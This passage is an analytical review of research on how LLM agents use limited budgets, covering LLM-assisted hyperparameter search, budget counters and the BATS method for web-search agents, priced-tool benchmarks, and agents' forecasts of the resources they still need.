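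Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the small and mid-sized models struggle to keep track of the state of the search. Their main evidence is that two methods using a language model as a surrogate ran out of memory about as often as random search. One method excludes failed runs from the data given to the surrogate, but the other includes them and still ran out of memory in 48 per cent of its runs. That is a failure to learn from results, which is different from losing count of the trials. None of the prompts included the remaining budget, in either trials or hours.

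The methods also ran different numbers of trials in the same amount of time, because trials that ran out of memory ended within about 30 seconds. Random search averaged 568 trials and TPE averaged 317.

### The Centaur optimiser

The best method in the table is Centaur, a hybrid (not the model of the same name trained on human choices). CMA-ES proposes every trial, but on a random 30 per cent of trials a language model can replace the proposal, and it nearly always does. The model is given the proposal, the centre, step size and shape of the distribution CMA-ES samples from, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. CMA-ES then updates on the result as if it had proposed the trial itself.

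The language model contributes knowledge that CMA-ES can't get from a list of scores. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61, and the language model changed it to 64 because graphics processors handle powers of two more efficiently. The language model also chose a more efficient pattern of attention, the mechanism the small model uses to relate words to one another. The trial produced the best result of the run up to that point.

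However, the benefit may be less direct than such examples suggest. In the run the paper analyses, the language model chose 88 of 275 trials and produced 6 of the 24 improvements. About 7 per cent of its trials led to improvements, compared with nearly 10 per cent for CMA-ES. Perhaps the model's trials mainly help by moving CMA-ES's sampling distribution to better regions.

Centaur's prompt contains a rule for exploration and exploitation, but the rule depends on the step size, not the remaining budget. The model should exploit near the centre of the cloud when the step size is small, and help with its own knowledge when the step size is large, because CMA-ES is then still exploring. A Centaur run that turned to exploitation near the end would therefore not be evidence of budget awareness.

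Letting Qwen3.5-27B choose 80 per cent of the trials instead of 50 per cent worsened the best result from 0.9746 to 0.9902. CMA-ES alone reached 0.9785. The figures for 50 and 80 per cent come from only two repetitions.

### When only the last run counts

Huai and colleagues use a third measure of success, besides total reward and the best result found. After a baseline run, the agent chooses the settings for five more runs, and only the result of the fifth counts. Of the three measures, this is the only one under which "explore early, exploit late" is almost exactly right, because the agent can use the first four runs purely to explore and should use the last to run the settings with the best predicted result.

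Random search chooses its fifth run without using the results of the first four, and a user would normally keep the best of the five. Huai and colleagues therefore also report scores for the best run. In both columns, 0 means no improvement on the baseline and 1 means reaching a published reference result.

| | Last run | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 0.469 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 0.347 |
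| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.175 | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 0.195 |
| Random search | −0.034 | 0.325 |
| TPE | −0.113 | 0.298 |

When each method is scored by its best run, random search beats all six small open models and four of the six larger ones. It trails GPT-5.5 by a margin well within the uncertainty, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 beats it comfortably. Much of the agents' apparent advantage therefore comes from ending on a good configuration, which a standard optimiser could also do by repeating its best run at the end.

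On one task, classifying the nodes of a citation network, the paper prints every choice. The baseline accuracy is 83.5 per cent.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2 | 83.8 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.2 | 83.8 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.0 | 83.5 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.0 |

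Claude and GPT-5.5 found good settings in run 3 and repeated them in runs 4 and 5. The benchmark scores the last run, so the repeat in run 5 was right, but the one in run 4 wasted a trial because the agents could have tried new settings and still gone back. If the best run counted instead, both repeats would be wasted. Llama tried new settings in its last run and lost four percentage points, which was a mistake under the benchmark's rule but would be harmless if the best run counted.

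The agents may not have known that only the fifth run counted, because the prompts printed in the paper don't mention it. One prompt asks for the configuration "most likely to reduce" the error, which means exploiting every time. The template for the open models advises them to be conservative unless training is stalling or unstable, and allows them to keep the current settings. Its line for the remaining budget counts training epochs (passes through the training data), not the runs still to be chosen. An agent that followed these prompts would explore little, however well it could plan.

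Agents in longer runs also leave budget unused. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on GPT-5-mini two hours per task and found that they often stopped after a few working solutions without tuning them. In AIDE, one of the agent programs, plain instructions to tune raised scores about as much as a search rule that rewarded thorough tuning only late in the budget, so the timing of the reward seems to have added little.

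### Why the results disagree

The agents in AgenticBBO-Bench mostly beat the standard optimisers, while the models of Redko and colleagues lost wherever the search was hard. Task knowledge explains part of the difference. On six practical tasks, Chen and colleagues' agent scored 0.595 when the prompt included the names and meanings of the settings and 0.465 when it didn't. Both versions of the prompt stated the remaining trials, so budget information can't explain this gain. Task knowledge isn't always enough, however. Qwen3.5-27B lost to random search even though it had the meanings of its 14 settings.

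Access to code helps even when the model has no task knowledge. On the mathematical functions in AgenticBBO-Bench, which also come without a description, direct prompting scored 0.460, slightly below the 0.484 of CMA-ES. This fits the mixed record of the models that Redko and colleagues prompted directly. With code, the same model scored 0.661 and beat every standard optimiser. Code let it fit a model to the data instead of guessing the next point from a list of numbers. In the *autoresearch* study, access to code instead means that the language model rewrites the training program itself, so it can make changes outside the standard optimisers' search space.

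Results also differ greatly between model generations. Chen and colleagues gave all seven models code and the same anonymous function with ten inputs. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study by Redko and colleagues, scored 0.159. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.552, the Gaussian-process baseline 0.572 and GPT-6 Astra 0.664. Each figure comes from a single run, but the range is wide enough to suggest that findings about greedy search in older models may not apply to the newest ones.

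### Replacing the agent partway through

One experiment in AgenticBBO-Bench bears more directly on budget use because it separates the first third of a run from the rest. On four tasks, an agent chose the first 16 of 50 trials, or the first 8 of 25. A standard optimiser then chose the remaining trials, starting from the agent's results.

| Who chose the trials | Score |
|---|---|
| Agent throughout | 0.569 |
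| Agent, then TuRBO | 0.570 |
| Agent, then GP-BO | 0.524 |
| TuRBO throughout | 0.475 |

The agent's advantage over TuRBO came entirely from its early choices. After the handover, TuRBO did as well as the agent, although the agent could see the number of remaining trials before every choice and TuRBO does not use that number. The test could have revealed a difference, because about 78 per cent of the score's weight falls on results after the handover, and GP-BO did clearly worse in the same position. The agent may have adjusted its later choices to the shrinking budget, but any such adjustment gave it no measurable advantage on these four tasks.

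## Budget counters and priced actions in tool-using agents

Chen and colleagues never ran their agent without the count of remaining trials, so their results can't show what the count contributed. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared agents with and without a budget counter on answering questions by searching the web. They argue that ordinary agents lack budget awareness and that the counter can supply it.

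Their agents have two tools. *Search* returns titles, snippets and addresses, and *browse* fetches a whole page. Each tool $i$ has its own cap of $b_i$ calls per question, and the goal is to answer as many questions correctly as possible within the caps:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat y_\pi(x)=y(x)\}\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_i(x;\pi)\le b_i\ \text{ for every tool } i \text{ and question } x$$

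Here $\pi$ is the agent's way of choosing actions, $\hat y_\pi(x)$ is its answer to question $x$, $y(x)$ is the correct answer, and $c_i(x;\pi)$ is the number of calls it makes to tool $i$. The budget only limits the number of calls, so the agent gets no credit for leaving some unused.

Money comes in only afterwards, when the team calculates what each answer cost in tokens and tool calls together:

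$$C(x;\pi)=c_{\text{token}}(x;\pi)+\sum_i c_i(x;\pi)\,P_i$$

$P_i$ is the price of one call, set at a tenth of a cent for both tools. Most of the cost comes from tokens. With caps of 100, the plain agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro made 14.2 searches and opened 1.4 pages per question, at a total cost of 9.9 cents, of which the calls accounted for about 1.6 cents.

Their budget counter, called *Budget Tracker*, appears after every tool result and counts searches and page visits separately. The agent's opening instructions also contain advice for four budget levels:

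| Share of budget left | Searches per step | Pages per step | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3 to 5 varied queries | Up to 2 or 3 | Explore broadly |
| 30% to 70% | 2 or 3 precise queries | 1 or 2 | Close the main gaps |
| 10% to 30% | 1 focused query | At most 1 | Check one fact or answer |
| Under 10% | One call in total, if essential | (same call) | Avoid the depleted tool |

### Gains from the counter

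The team tested three models on BrowseComp (1,266 questions that require persistent browsing), its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH (289 questions), and HLE-Search (200 exam questions that require a search). Each tool had a cap of 100 calls. The table shows the mean percentage of correct answers over three runs, without and with the counter, and the reported spread.

| | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
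|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6 ± 1.2 → 14.6 ± 1.2 | 31.5 ± 1.5 → 32.9 ± 0.5 | 20.5 ± 0.5 → 21.8 ± 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7 ± 0.5 → 10.7 ± 0.2 | 26.5 ± 0.7 → 28.7 ± 1.7 | 14.7 ± 1.1 → 17.3 ± 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2 ± 0.6 → 14.0 ± 0.5 | 29.1 ± 1.7 → 31.1 ± 1.2 | 20.5 ± 0.5 → 23.0 ± 0.5 |

All nine comparisons favour the counter, which would be unlikely if it had no effect, but the individual gains are small. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, the range is 11.4 to 13.8 without the counter and 13.4 to 15.8 with it, so the two overlap. The ranges are clearly separate in only three comparisons: Gemini 2.5 Flash on BrowseComp, and Claude Sonnet 4 on BrowseComp and HLE-Search.

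The team also varied the cap for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp.

| | Cap per tool | Correct | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 cents |
| Plain agent | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0 cents |
| Plain agent | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 cents |
| Agent with counter | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 cents |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the last two rows, in which the agent with the counter matches the plain agent's accuracy with a tenth of the cap and 31 per cent lower cost. When both agents had a cap of 10, the one with the counter was 2.5 percentage points more accurate, but it also cost about 31 per cent more and opened nearly twice as many pages.

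The plain agent's results suggest how much such figures can vary. When the cap rose from 30 to 50, its accuracy rose from 10.5 to 12.4 per cent, although it made only 0.2 more searches per question. Some of this gain may be real, since 9 per cent of the questions had reached the cap of 30. But the paper describes a difference of 2.1 points between caps of 30 and 100 as accuracy that "barely changes", and this is slightly more than the gain the paper attributes to the counter at a cap of 100.

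The largest gain came in programming. On the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 50 tool calls, Gemini 3 Flash solved 36.8 per cent without the counter and 55.4 per cent with it. Both versions used about 46 calls per task. With a limit of 70, the counter raised the share solved from 63.0 to 70.0 per cent, a smaller gain of 7 points. The 50-call limit was evidently tight, because the agent without the counter improved by 26 points with 20 more calls. Without the counter, an agent may still be running tests when the harness stops it, so the counter plausibly helps it finish a repair in time.

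On BrowseComp, though, the plain agent's lower score can't be due to running out of budget, because Gemini 2.5 Pro never reached the cap of 100. Any benefit from the counter must have come from a change in how the agent searched.

### BATS

*BATS* (budget-aware test-time scaling) adds planning and checking to the counter. The agent first sorts the clues in a question into exploration clues, which are broad (such as a person's profession) and can produce candidates, and verification clues, which are narrow details that can confirm or rule out a candidate. It starts with exploration clues because searching for a narrow detail can use up calls without producing a candidate. It keeps a branching checklist of steps, records how many calls each one used, and revises the list based on the remaining budget.

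When the agent proposes an answer, a second prompt asks the model to compare it with every clue and choose one of three verdicts:

- *Success*, if the answer satisfies every clue.
- *Continue*, if a few clues remain unverified, the line of search is promising, and there is enough budget to pursue it.
- *Pivot*, if the plan has a basic flaw, searches keep failing, or too little budget is left to rescue the current plan.

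After verifying an answer, the full version of BATS stores it and starts a new attempt with the remaining calls, continuing until one of the budgets is used up. A model then picks the best of the stored answers. The team tested the components with an early-stopping version, which ends at the first verified answer. All figures in the table are for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a cap of 100 calls per tool.

| | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
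|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 12.6 | 31.5 | 20.5 |
| Early-stopping BATS without planning or verification | 14.6 | 32.9 | 21.5 |
| Early-stopping BATS without verification | 15.4 | 37.7 | 22.0 |
| Early-stopping BATS without planning | 17.0 | 34.6 | 20.0 |
| Early-stopping BATS | 18.7 | 39.1 | 23.0 |
| Full BATS | 24.6 | 46.0 | 27.0 |

Without planning and verification, BATS scores almost exactly the same as the agent with the counter. The 12-point gain on BrowseComp therefore divides into about 2 points for the counter, 4 for planning and verification, and 6 for further attempts after the first verified answer. Those attempts use a lot of resources. Full BATS made 87 searches, opened 14 pages and cost $1.10 per question, about 11 times as much as the plain agent, although both had the same caps.

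On BrowseComp-ZH, BATS with early stopping reached over 37 per cent accuracy at about 23 cents per question. Running the plain agent several times and taking the most common answer gave a similar result at more than twice the cost. BATS is therefore more cost-efficient, but it is less clear that budget awareness is the reason, because no ablation keeps the planning and verification prompts while removing the remaining budget from them.

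### Information mixed with advice

Liu and colleagues base their claim that agents lack budget awareness largely on the finding that the plain agent behaved much the same when its cap on calls was higher. It made 13.8 searches per question with a cap of 30 and 14.2 with a cap of 100. But they also report that the plain agent didn't know how many calls it had left, so this result can't show whether it would have used that information.

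The agent with the counter also received advice on how to spend at each budget level and an instruction to justify its tool choices by the remaining budget. The counter, the advice or the instruction could have caused the gains, and the paper has no ablation that separates them.

With a cap of 100 searches, the advice may matter more than the count. When the cap was 30, the plain agent reached it on fewer than a tenth of the questions. Unless the counter greatly increased the number of searches, the agent stayed at the top budget level on most questions and followed the same advice to explore broadly the whole time. A fixed instruction to send several varied queries at once might have done as well without a counter.

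The advice also depends on the share of the budget left, when it should depend on the number of calls left, because the value of exploring depends on that number. Under these rules, an agent with 10 of 10 searches left should send three to five varied queries, and an agent with 10 of 100 left should send one focused query. The second agent has probably learned more, which could justify a narrower search, but the advice would differ even if both agents knew the same things.

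An independent test suggests that a model may follow the advice and ignore the budget. In *JET*, Choi, Han and Lee (2026) tested Budget Tracker, with adapted advice and a budget of 29 tool calls, on two small open models answering questions about program code. With the tracker, Qwen3-8B made 44 per cent more calls on one benchmark and 31 per cent more on the other, and its scores fell slightly. Ministral-3-8B's number of calls and scores hardly changed. Choi and colleagues attribute Qwen's increase to the advice to explore broadly, though they didn't test the counter without that advice.

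These agents did not need more calls. When Choi and colleagues forced them to answer after every step, the average score levelled off while many runs were still making calls. The advice in Budget Tracker assumes that an agent stops too early, as the search agents seemed to do.

Unused budget isn't always the obstacle, either. In *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), which tests how well agents develop research ideas, five open models used between 21 and 38 per cent of an allowance of 20 tool calls. How much of it a model used had no relation to whether a larger allowance improved its score. (The test covered only ten papers.)

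### Counters without advice on spending

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested a budget counter without any advice on how to use the budget. Their agents answered questions by searching a small collection of texts and could take at most eight actions, including giving the answer. The experimenters made the search tool return irrelevant paragraphs throughout some runs and for only part of others.

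One prompt told the agent that it could also answer from memory. A second prompt added the limit of eight actions, a counter after every result, and a warning that an unanswered question counts as wrong. Averaged over patterns of tool failure, the second prompt raised success from 21 to 33 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and by four to six points for three other open models. Some of the gain may come from the warning, but none can come from advice about how to search at each budget level, because the prompt gave no such advice.

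The models mostly treated the action count as a deadline for answering. The three smaller models gave 51 to 79 per cent of their answers on the last action when search never worked. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit to 16, the median answer moved from the eighth action to the 16th. After seven useless results, agents typically answered if they had one action left but kept searching if they had nine. This is strong evidence that even small models can read a remaining budget and act on it.

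They used the budget crudely, making about twice as many tool calls in the longer runs with no gain in success. Under a pure cap, searching until the deadline does not lower the score, but we can then infer little about the evidence from when the agent stops. The larger Qwen3-32B usually answered around the sixth action, and only one action later when the limit doubled, though it also made 46 per cent more calls with no gain in success.

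Nabi and colleagues varied information and advice separately for program-repair agents with a cap on tokens. The agents succeeded in 58.0 per cent of runs with a countdown after each turn, 58.7 per cent with a neutral line in its place, and 56.5 per cent when the cap was announced together with advice to plan the work and stay within it. With 138 runs per version, these differences are too small to be meaningful. The cap allowed only about two attempts, so the model had little to plan. Nabi and colleagues suggest that a limit on actions might give a different result, because an agent can count its actions but can't reliably count its tokens.

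The most direct test would show an agent a *false* counter and see whether its behaviour follows it. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes such a test, but for a controller trained to steer another model's reasoning on competition mathematics. When the true percentage of budget left was replaced with a random one, or removed, token use largely stopped tracking the requested budget. Accuracy levelled off at 34.7 per cent with random percentages and at 53.9 per cent with none, so showing a false number reduced accuracy more than showing no number. This controller had learned in training to rely on the percentage, and there appears to be no published test of a false counter on a tool-using agent that relies on prompting alone.

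### When the budget crosses the price of a better tool

EcoAgent-Bench tests how agents choose among priced tools when the right tool depends on the question. Its 304 tasks fall into five groups.

| Group | Tasks | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that cheap searches can't answer | 115 | Pay for deep research |
| Choice between a cheap and an expensive model | 100 | Pay for the expensive model on half |
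| Questions that a cheap search can answer | 72 | Don't pay for deep research |
| Questions with a false premise | 10 | Look for evidence, then decline to answer |
| Questions with attached files | 7 | Pay for the expensive model on four |

Wu and colleagues ran seven agents, but only three, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used the priced tools. The other four were coding agents in ordinary file workspaces with a separate price list. The team estimated their costs afterwards from running time and changed files, so the results don't show whether these four chose tools economically.

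To succeed, an agent must answer correctly without overspending and, on most tasks, consult the evidence. Claude Sonnet succeeded on 24.0 per cent of all tasks, Gemini on 17.4 per cent and GPT-5.4 on 3.9 per cent. The overall rate can be misleading, because a scripted agent that always pays for the expensive option, and is then given the correct answer, scores 76.3 per cent overall but 12 per cent on the 82 tasks where saving or stopping is right.

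The most informative experiment varies GPT-5.4's budget from below to above the price of the deep-research route, about 322 units. Above that price, the model should have switched to this route on all 115 questions, but even with the largest budget it did so on only three.

In 64 to 79 per cent of these episodes, GPT-5.4 called no tool, so it never received results showing that the cheap evidence was insufficient. The episodes therefore don't establish that it can't compare a price with a budget. A cleaner test would freeze an episode after the cheap searches have failed and ask the model for its next action twice, once with 250 units left, too few for the research tool's price of 260, and once with 300, which is enough.

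An agent can also spend so much of its budget on cheap tools that too little remains for a better one. In one example, the question was which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers to, and the budget was 480 units. GPT-5.4 spent 228 units searching the local files and the web, then declined to answer. It had 252 units left, and deep research cost 260. The paper doesn't report whether GPT-5.4 declined for that reason. In Bayesian optimisation, the rule that divides expected improvement by cost fails in the same way when small trials use up the budget needed for the one large trial worth running. To avoid this, an agent has to forecast the cost of a whole sequence of actions, an ability that Lin and colleagues test separately. The harness can also help, as in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), where the planner rejects a plan if its predicted cost exceeds the remaining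 budget.

Wu and colleagues ran the opposite test on the 72 questions that cheap searches can answer. A larger budget should have made no difference on these questions, because the extra money wasn't needed. The table shows average spending.

| | Budget 90 | Budget 240 | Budget 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 |

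All three models spent more when the budget was larger, so they seemed to respond to it, but the response was unhelpful. They did not use the budget to decide which tool was worth buying. With the largest budget, Gemini bought unnecessary deep research in a fifth of the episodes. On average, Claude Sonnet and Gemini exceeded the smallest budget.

All of these sweeps ran one episode per question at each budget, and only GPT-5.4 was tested in the setup where the larger budgets were enough for deep research. Newer models might do better.

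### Knowing when to stop

On the ten false-premise questions, the agent should look for evidence and then report that there isn't enough to answer. Wu and colleagues give only a combined score for these and the 72 cheap questions. Claude Sonnet, Gemini and GPT-5.4 succeeded on six, five and four of the 82 tasks, so they handled at most that many false-premise questions correctly. The coding agent on Claude Opus 4.8 failed only three of the 82, so it handled at least seven of the ten correctly, although its score doesn't measure economical tool use.

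With priced tools, the models often declined the wrong questions. On the 294 questions that have answers, Gemini declined 59 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 declined 47 per cent of the time, so a reluctance to decline doesn't explain their poor results.

Zhang and colleagues examined a similar failure more closely by asking the agents, on a separate copy of the conversation, whether the last search result was useful. When the search tool was broken throughout, the agents called 97 to 100 per cent of its results useless. But after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents went on to answer in at most 7 per cent of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered on its own in only one of 284 such cases, although it was right in 114 of them when the harness forced it to answer at that point.

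Zhang and colleagues added a price per search to the budget prompt, which should make stopping more attractive. A correct answer earned one point and each search cost 0.05. The three smaller open models still waited for the deadline, so seven useless searches could cost them 0.35 points. The price did make Claude Haiku 4.5 search less. It answered almost every question and, after search costs, scored 0.15 points more per question than with the basic prompt. But its decision to stop still depended little on whether the recent results had been useful.

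A harness that removed the search tool after five useless results in a row raised success for all four open models and for Claude Haiku 4.5. The open models' typical stopping point also stayed the same when the limit doubled. (Qwen2.5-7B often answered before the rule could apply, whichever limit it had.)

Agents also struggle to divide one budget among many questions. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how to allocate a limited number of web search or calculator calls across questions, using seven models. The models often exceeded budgets stated in the prompt, and information about costs sometimes made their choices worse. Even without a limit, GPT-5.5 used web search on 32 per cent of the questions in one task and scored 0.85, no better than without search. Searching on the best 39 per cent, chosen with hindsight, would have raised the score to 0.94, so the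 model made close to the ideal number of calls but made many of them on the wrong questions.

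## Can agents forecast what they still need to spend?

A budget counter shows how much is left, but whether that is enough depends on how much the rest of the task will use. With 1,000 tokens left, an agent that needs another 300 can check its answer, while one that needs another 5,000 should stop or ask for more. A harness can measure past spending exactly but can only estimate what is still to come. The agent seems well placed to make that estimate, since it has access to its own plan.

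In *BAGEN*, published in June 2026, Lin and colleagues tested such forecasts in five models across four environments.

### Recording a run and replaying it

The team let an agent work through a task and recorded the resources each turn used. Then, for every turn but the last, they showed the same model the record up to the end of that turn. Each time, the prompt gave a limit for the whole task and listed what every completed turn had used, so the model didn't have to keep track. The model had to answer with a range for the resources still needed, such as 800 to 1,100 tokens, or with "impossible" if it thought the task could no longer succeed within the limit.

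The environments cover internal and external budgets:

- *Sokoban* is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull them back, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The limit is 2,500 tokens.
- *Search-R1* asks questions that may need several searches, with a limit of 3,500 tokens.
- *SWE-bench* asks the agent to repair reported faults in real software. The forecasts are again in tokens.
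- *Warehouse* simulates a firm that orders, stores and sells electronics over several months. It has separate limits on money, time and storage space.

Warehouse has no natural point at which a run succeeds, because more cash is always better. The team therefore set a cash target and three limits for each run after it had finished, chosen so that half of the runs met them and half did not. The agent could not have been working towards the target during the run.

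### Scoring a range

For runs that succeeded, the score rewards a range that contains the true remaining cost and is narrow. If the true cost is $R$ and the model answers with the range from $L$ to $H$, the score is

$$S=\begin{cases}\max\!\left(0,\;1-\dfrac{H-L}{R}\right) & \text{if } L\le R\le H\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the rest of a run used 1,000 tokens.

| Forecast | Contains 1,000? | Score |
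|---|---|---|
| 800 to 1,100 | Yes | 0.7 |
| 600 to 1,500 | Yes | 0.1 |
| 200 to 1,300 | Yes | 0 |
| 700 to 950 | No | 0 |
| "Impossible" | – | 0 |

This score favours taking some risk. Suppose a model knows only that the remaining cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 500 to 1,500 tokens. The full range always covers the true cost but scores only about 0.09 on average. The best answer is roughly 960 to 1,500, which scores about 0.30 on average and misses 46 per cent of the time. The prompt also specified no confidence level, only that the range should be as tight as possible while still covering the true cost. A hit rate of 50 per cent is therefore not a failure in itself.

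### Doing a task and forecasting its cost

The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded, followed by the percentage of ranges that contained the true cost. (The published results also include an average reward, but in several rows it is higher than the hit rate, which the formula above rules out.)

| Success / hit rate | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
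| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9 / 30.3 | 75.8 / 23.1 | 56.2 / 46.4 | – / 35.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8 / 22.3 | 71.1 / 36.5 | 51.6 / 45.1 | – / 17.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8 / 23.2 | 53.9 / 20.7 | 39.1 / 8.8 | – / 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8 / 44.3 | 68.0 / 21.4 | 35.2 / 36.0 | – / 24.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3 / 6.5 | 35.2 / 0.0 | 7.0 / 10.8 | – / 17.3 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that budget awareness is largely separate from skill at the task, and report a correlation of about 0.35. In the introduction, this is the correlation between task success and the hit rate, but in the results it is the correlation between task success and how well a model predicts whether a run can still succeed.

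Across the 15 pairs in the table that have a success rate, the correlation between success and hit rate is about 0.44. It falls to about zero without Qwen3-235B, which was the worst at all three tasks. The correlation therefore comes mostly from one model that was bad at both the tasks and the forecasts, and among the four stronger models there is no sign that better agents forecast better. However, those four models give only 12 pairs, and some of the hit rates are based on little data. Opus and Sonnet averaged fewer than two turns in Search-R1, so 128 runs produced only about 100 forecasts for each.

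Judging whether a run can still succeed is simpler than estimating its cost, but the models often got that wrong too. Lin and colleagues score these judgements with macro-F1, which averages how well a model identifies feasible cases and how well it identifies impossible ones. After the first turn in Warehouse, Opus and Sonnet both scored 33.3 per cent, the same score a model would get by always giving the same answer when half the cases are feasible. Over all turns, Opus scored 63.2 per cent and Sonnet 64.9 per cent, so seeing more of the run evidently helped.

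The models revise their judgements as a run unfolds, sometimes in the wrong direction. Gemini's score on Sokoban rose from 40.0 per cent after the first turn to 61.9 per cent over all turns, but Qwen's on SWE-bench fell from 47.6 to 35.1 per cent.

A useful check on a forecast is to compare it with a simple extrapolation from past use. For example, an agent that has spent $60,000 in 3 of 12 turns would spend another $180,000 if it continued at the same rate. For storage space in Warehouse, the midpoints of the models' forecast ranges were mostly closer to the truth than this kind of extrapolation, especially early in a run. For money, extrapolation was often about as accurate as the models.

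### Optimism and late alarms

When a range missed the true cost, it was more often too low than too high. This held for all 20 combinations of model and environment, at every stage of the run. Within an environment, weaker models were more optimistic, which Lin and colleagues interpret as overconfidence.

The models were also slow to detect failure. After using 60 per cent of the budget in runs that eventually failed, they still judged success possible more than 70 per cent of the time. Their judgements changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save.

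The early part of a run may not reveal how it will end, so a late alarm doesn't necessarily mean the model forecasts badly. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, examined 147,002 recorded coding runs by open models, with repeated attempts at many of the tasks. They trained several programs to predict success from the first part of a run. After 20,000 tokens, when nearly all the runs were still going, a small language model trained for this purpose was no better than guessing at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, with an accuracy of 50 per cent. Its predictions could be useful across different tasks, because some tasks are harder than others, but they didn't show whether a particular attempt was going badly.

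These predictors were separate from the agents, so an agent might have had information about its own progress that the predictors lacked. Still, the result is a more modest standard for judging early forecasts than hindsight.

In other cases, agents carry on despite evidence that they need help. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) that on coding tasks that needed outside help, agents uncovered enough evidence of that need in 98.6 per cent of runs, but still used up their budget in 33.5 per cent.

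### Stopping at the first "impossible"

Lin and colleagues used recorded runs to calculate what would happen if a harness ended each run as soon as the model answered "impossible". Depending on the model, this would save 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens used in failed runs and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This saving does not account for the tokens needed to ask for a forecast after every turn.

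The environments differ widely, which the averages don't show. The table shows the percentage of tokens saved on failed runs. The last row shows how many times any of the five models answered "impossible" during a run that went on to succeed.

| | Search-R1 | Sokoban | SWE-bench | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.0 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 90.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.5 | 10.8 | 29.1 | 41.9 |
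| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 27.9 | 45.2 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 48.0 | 50.7 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.4 | 12.8 | 7.0 | 85.4 |
| False alarms, all models | 2 | 15 | 0 | 545 |

In the three token environments, false alarms were so rare that stopping seems to carry almost no risk. On SWE-bench, Gemini would have saved half the tokens it used in failed runs without losing any successes.

Warehouse has the largest savings and almost all the false alarms, including 176 from GPT-5.2. Each run yields ten forecasts, so those 176 must have come from at least 18 of the 64 runs that met their targets. Stopping at these false alarms would have lowered GPT-5.2's success rate in Warehouse by at least 14 percentage points. The published false-alarm rate is only 13.8 per cent because the denominator includes all forecasts, even those on runs that missed their targets. The Warehouse savings are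 also somewhat artificial, since the team added the targets afterwards.

Stopping a bad run helps most if the agent can use the saved budget for something better. Srinivasan and colleagues tested abandoning attempts that looked weak and restarting the same task. They replayed their recorded runs under a range of shared token limits and stopping thresholds. In 216 of 224 combinations, letting the original attempt continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost than restarting. A new attempt has to repeat exploration that the old one had already done. This result doesn't contradict the savings Lin and colleagues found, because their rule doesn't restart tasks, but it suggests that a harness should be careful about using those savings for a second attempt.

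### Training a model to forecast

Lin and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast the resources it would still need in an easier version of Sokoban. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples with correct answers, and then reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a formula rewards the good ones.

Before fine-tuning, the model was right in 25.5 per cent of test cases about whether the puzzle could still be finished. Half of the cases were feasible, so giving the same answer every time would have scored 50 per cent. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy to about 90 per cent. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and mainly needed to learn the format. The initial below-chance score fits this explanation, though the model may also have learned from the 794 training examples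 which positions can't be finished.

Estimating the cost was harder. The untrained model's ranges contained the true cost in 10.5 per cent of feasible cases. After both kinds of training, one version reached 47 per cent, and the midpoint of its range typically missed the true cost by 28 per cent.

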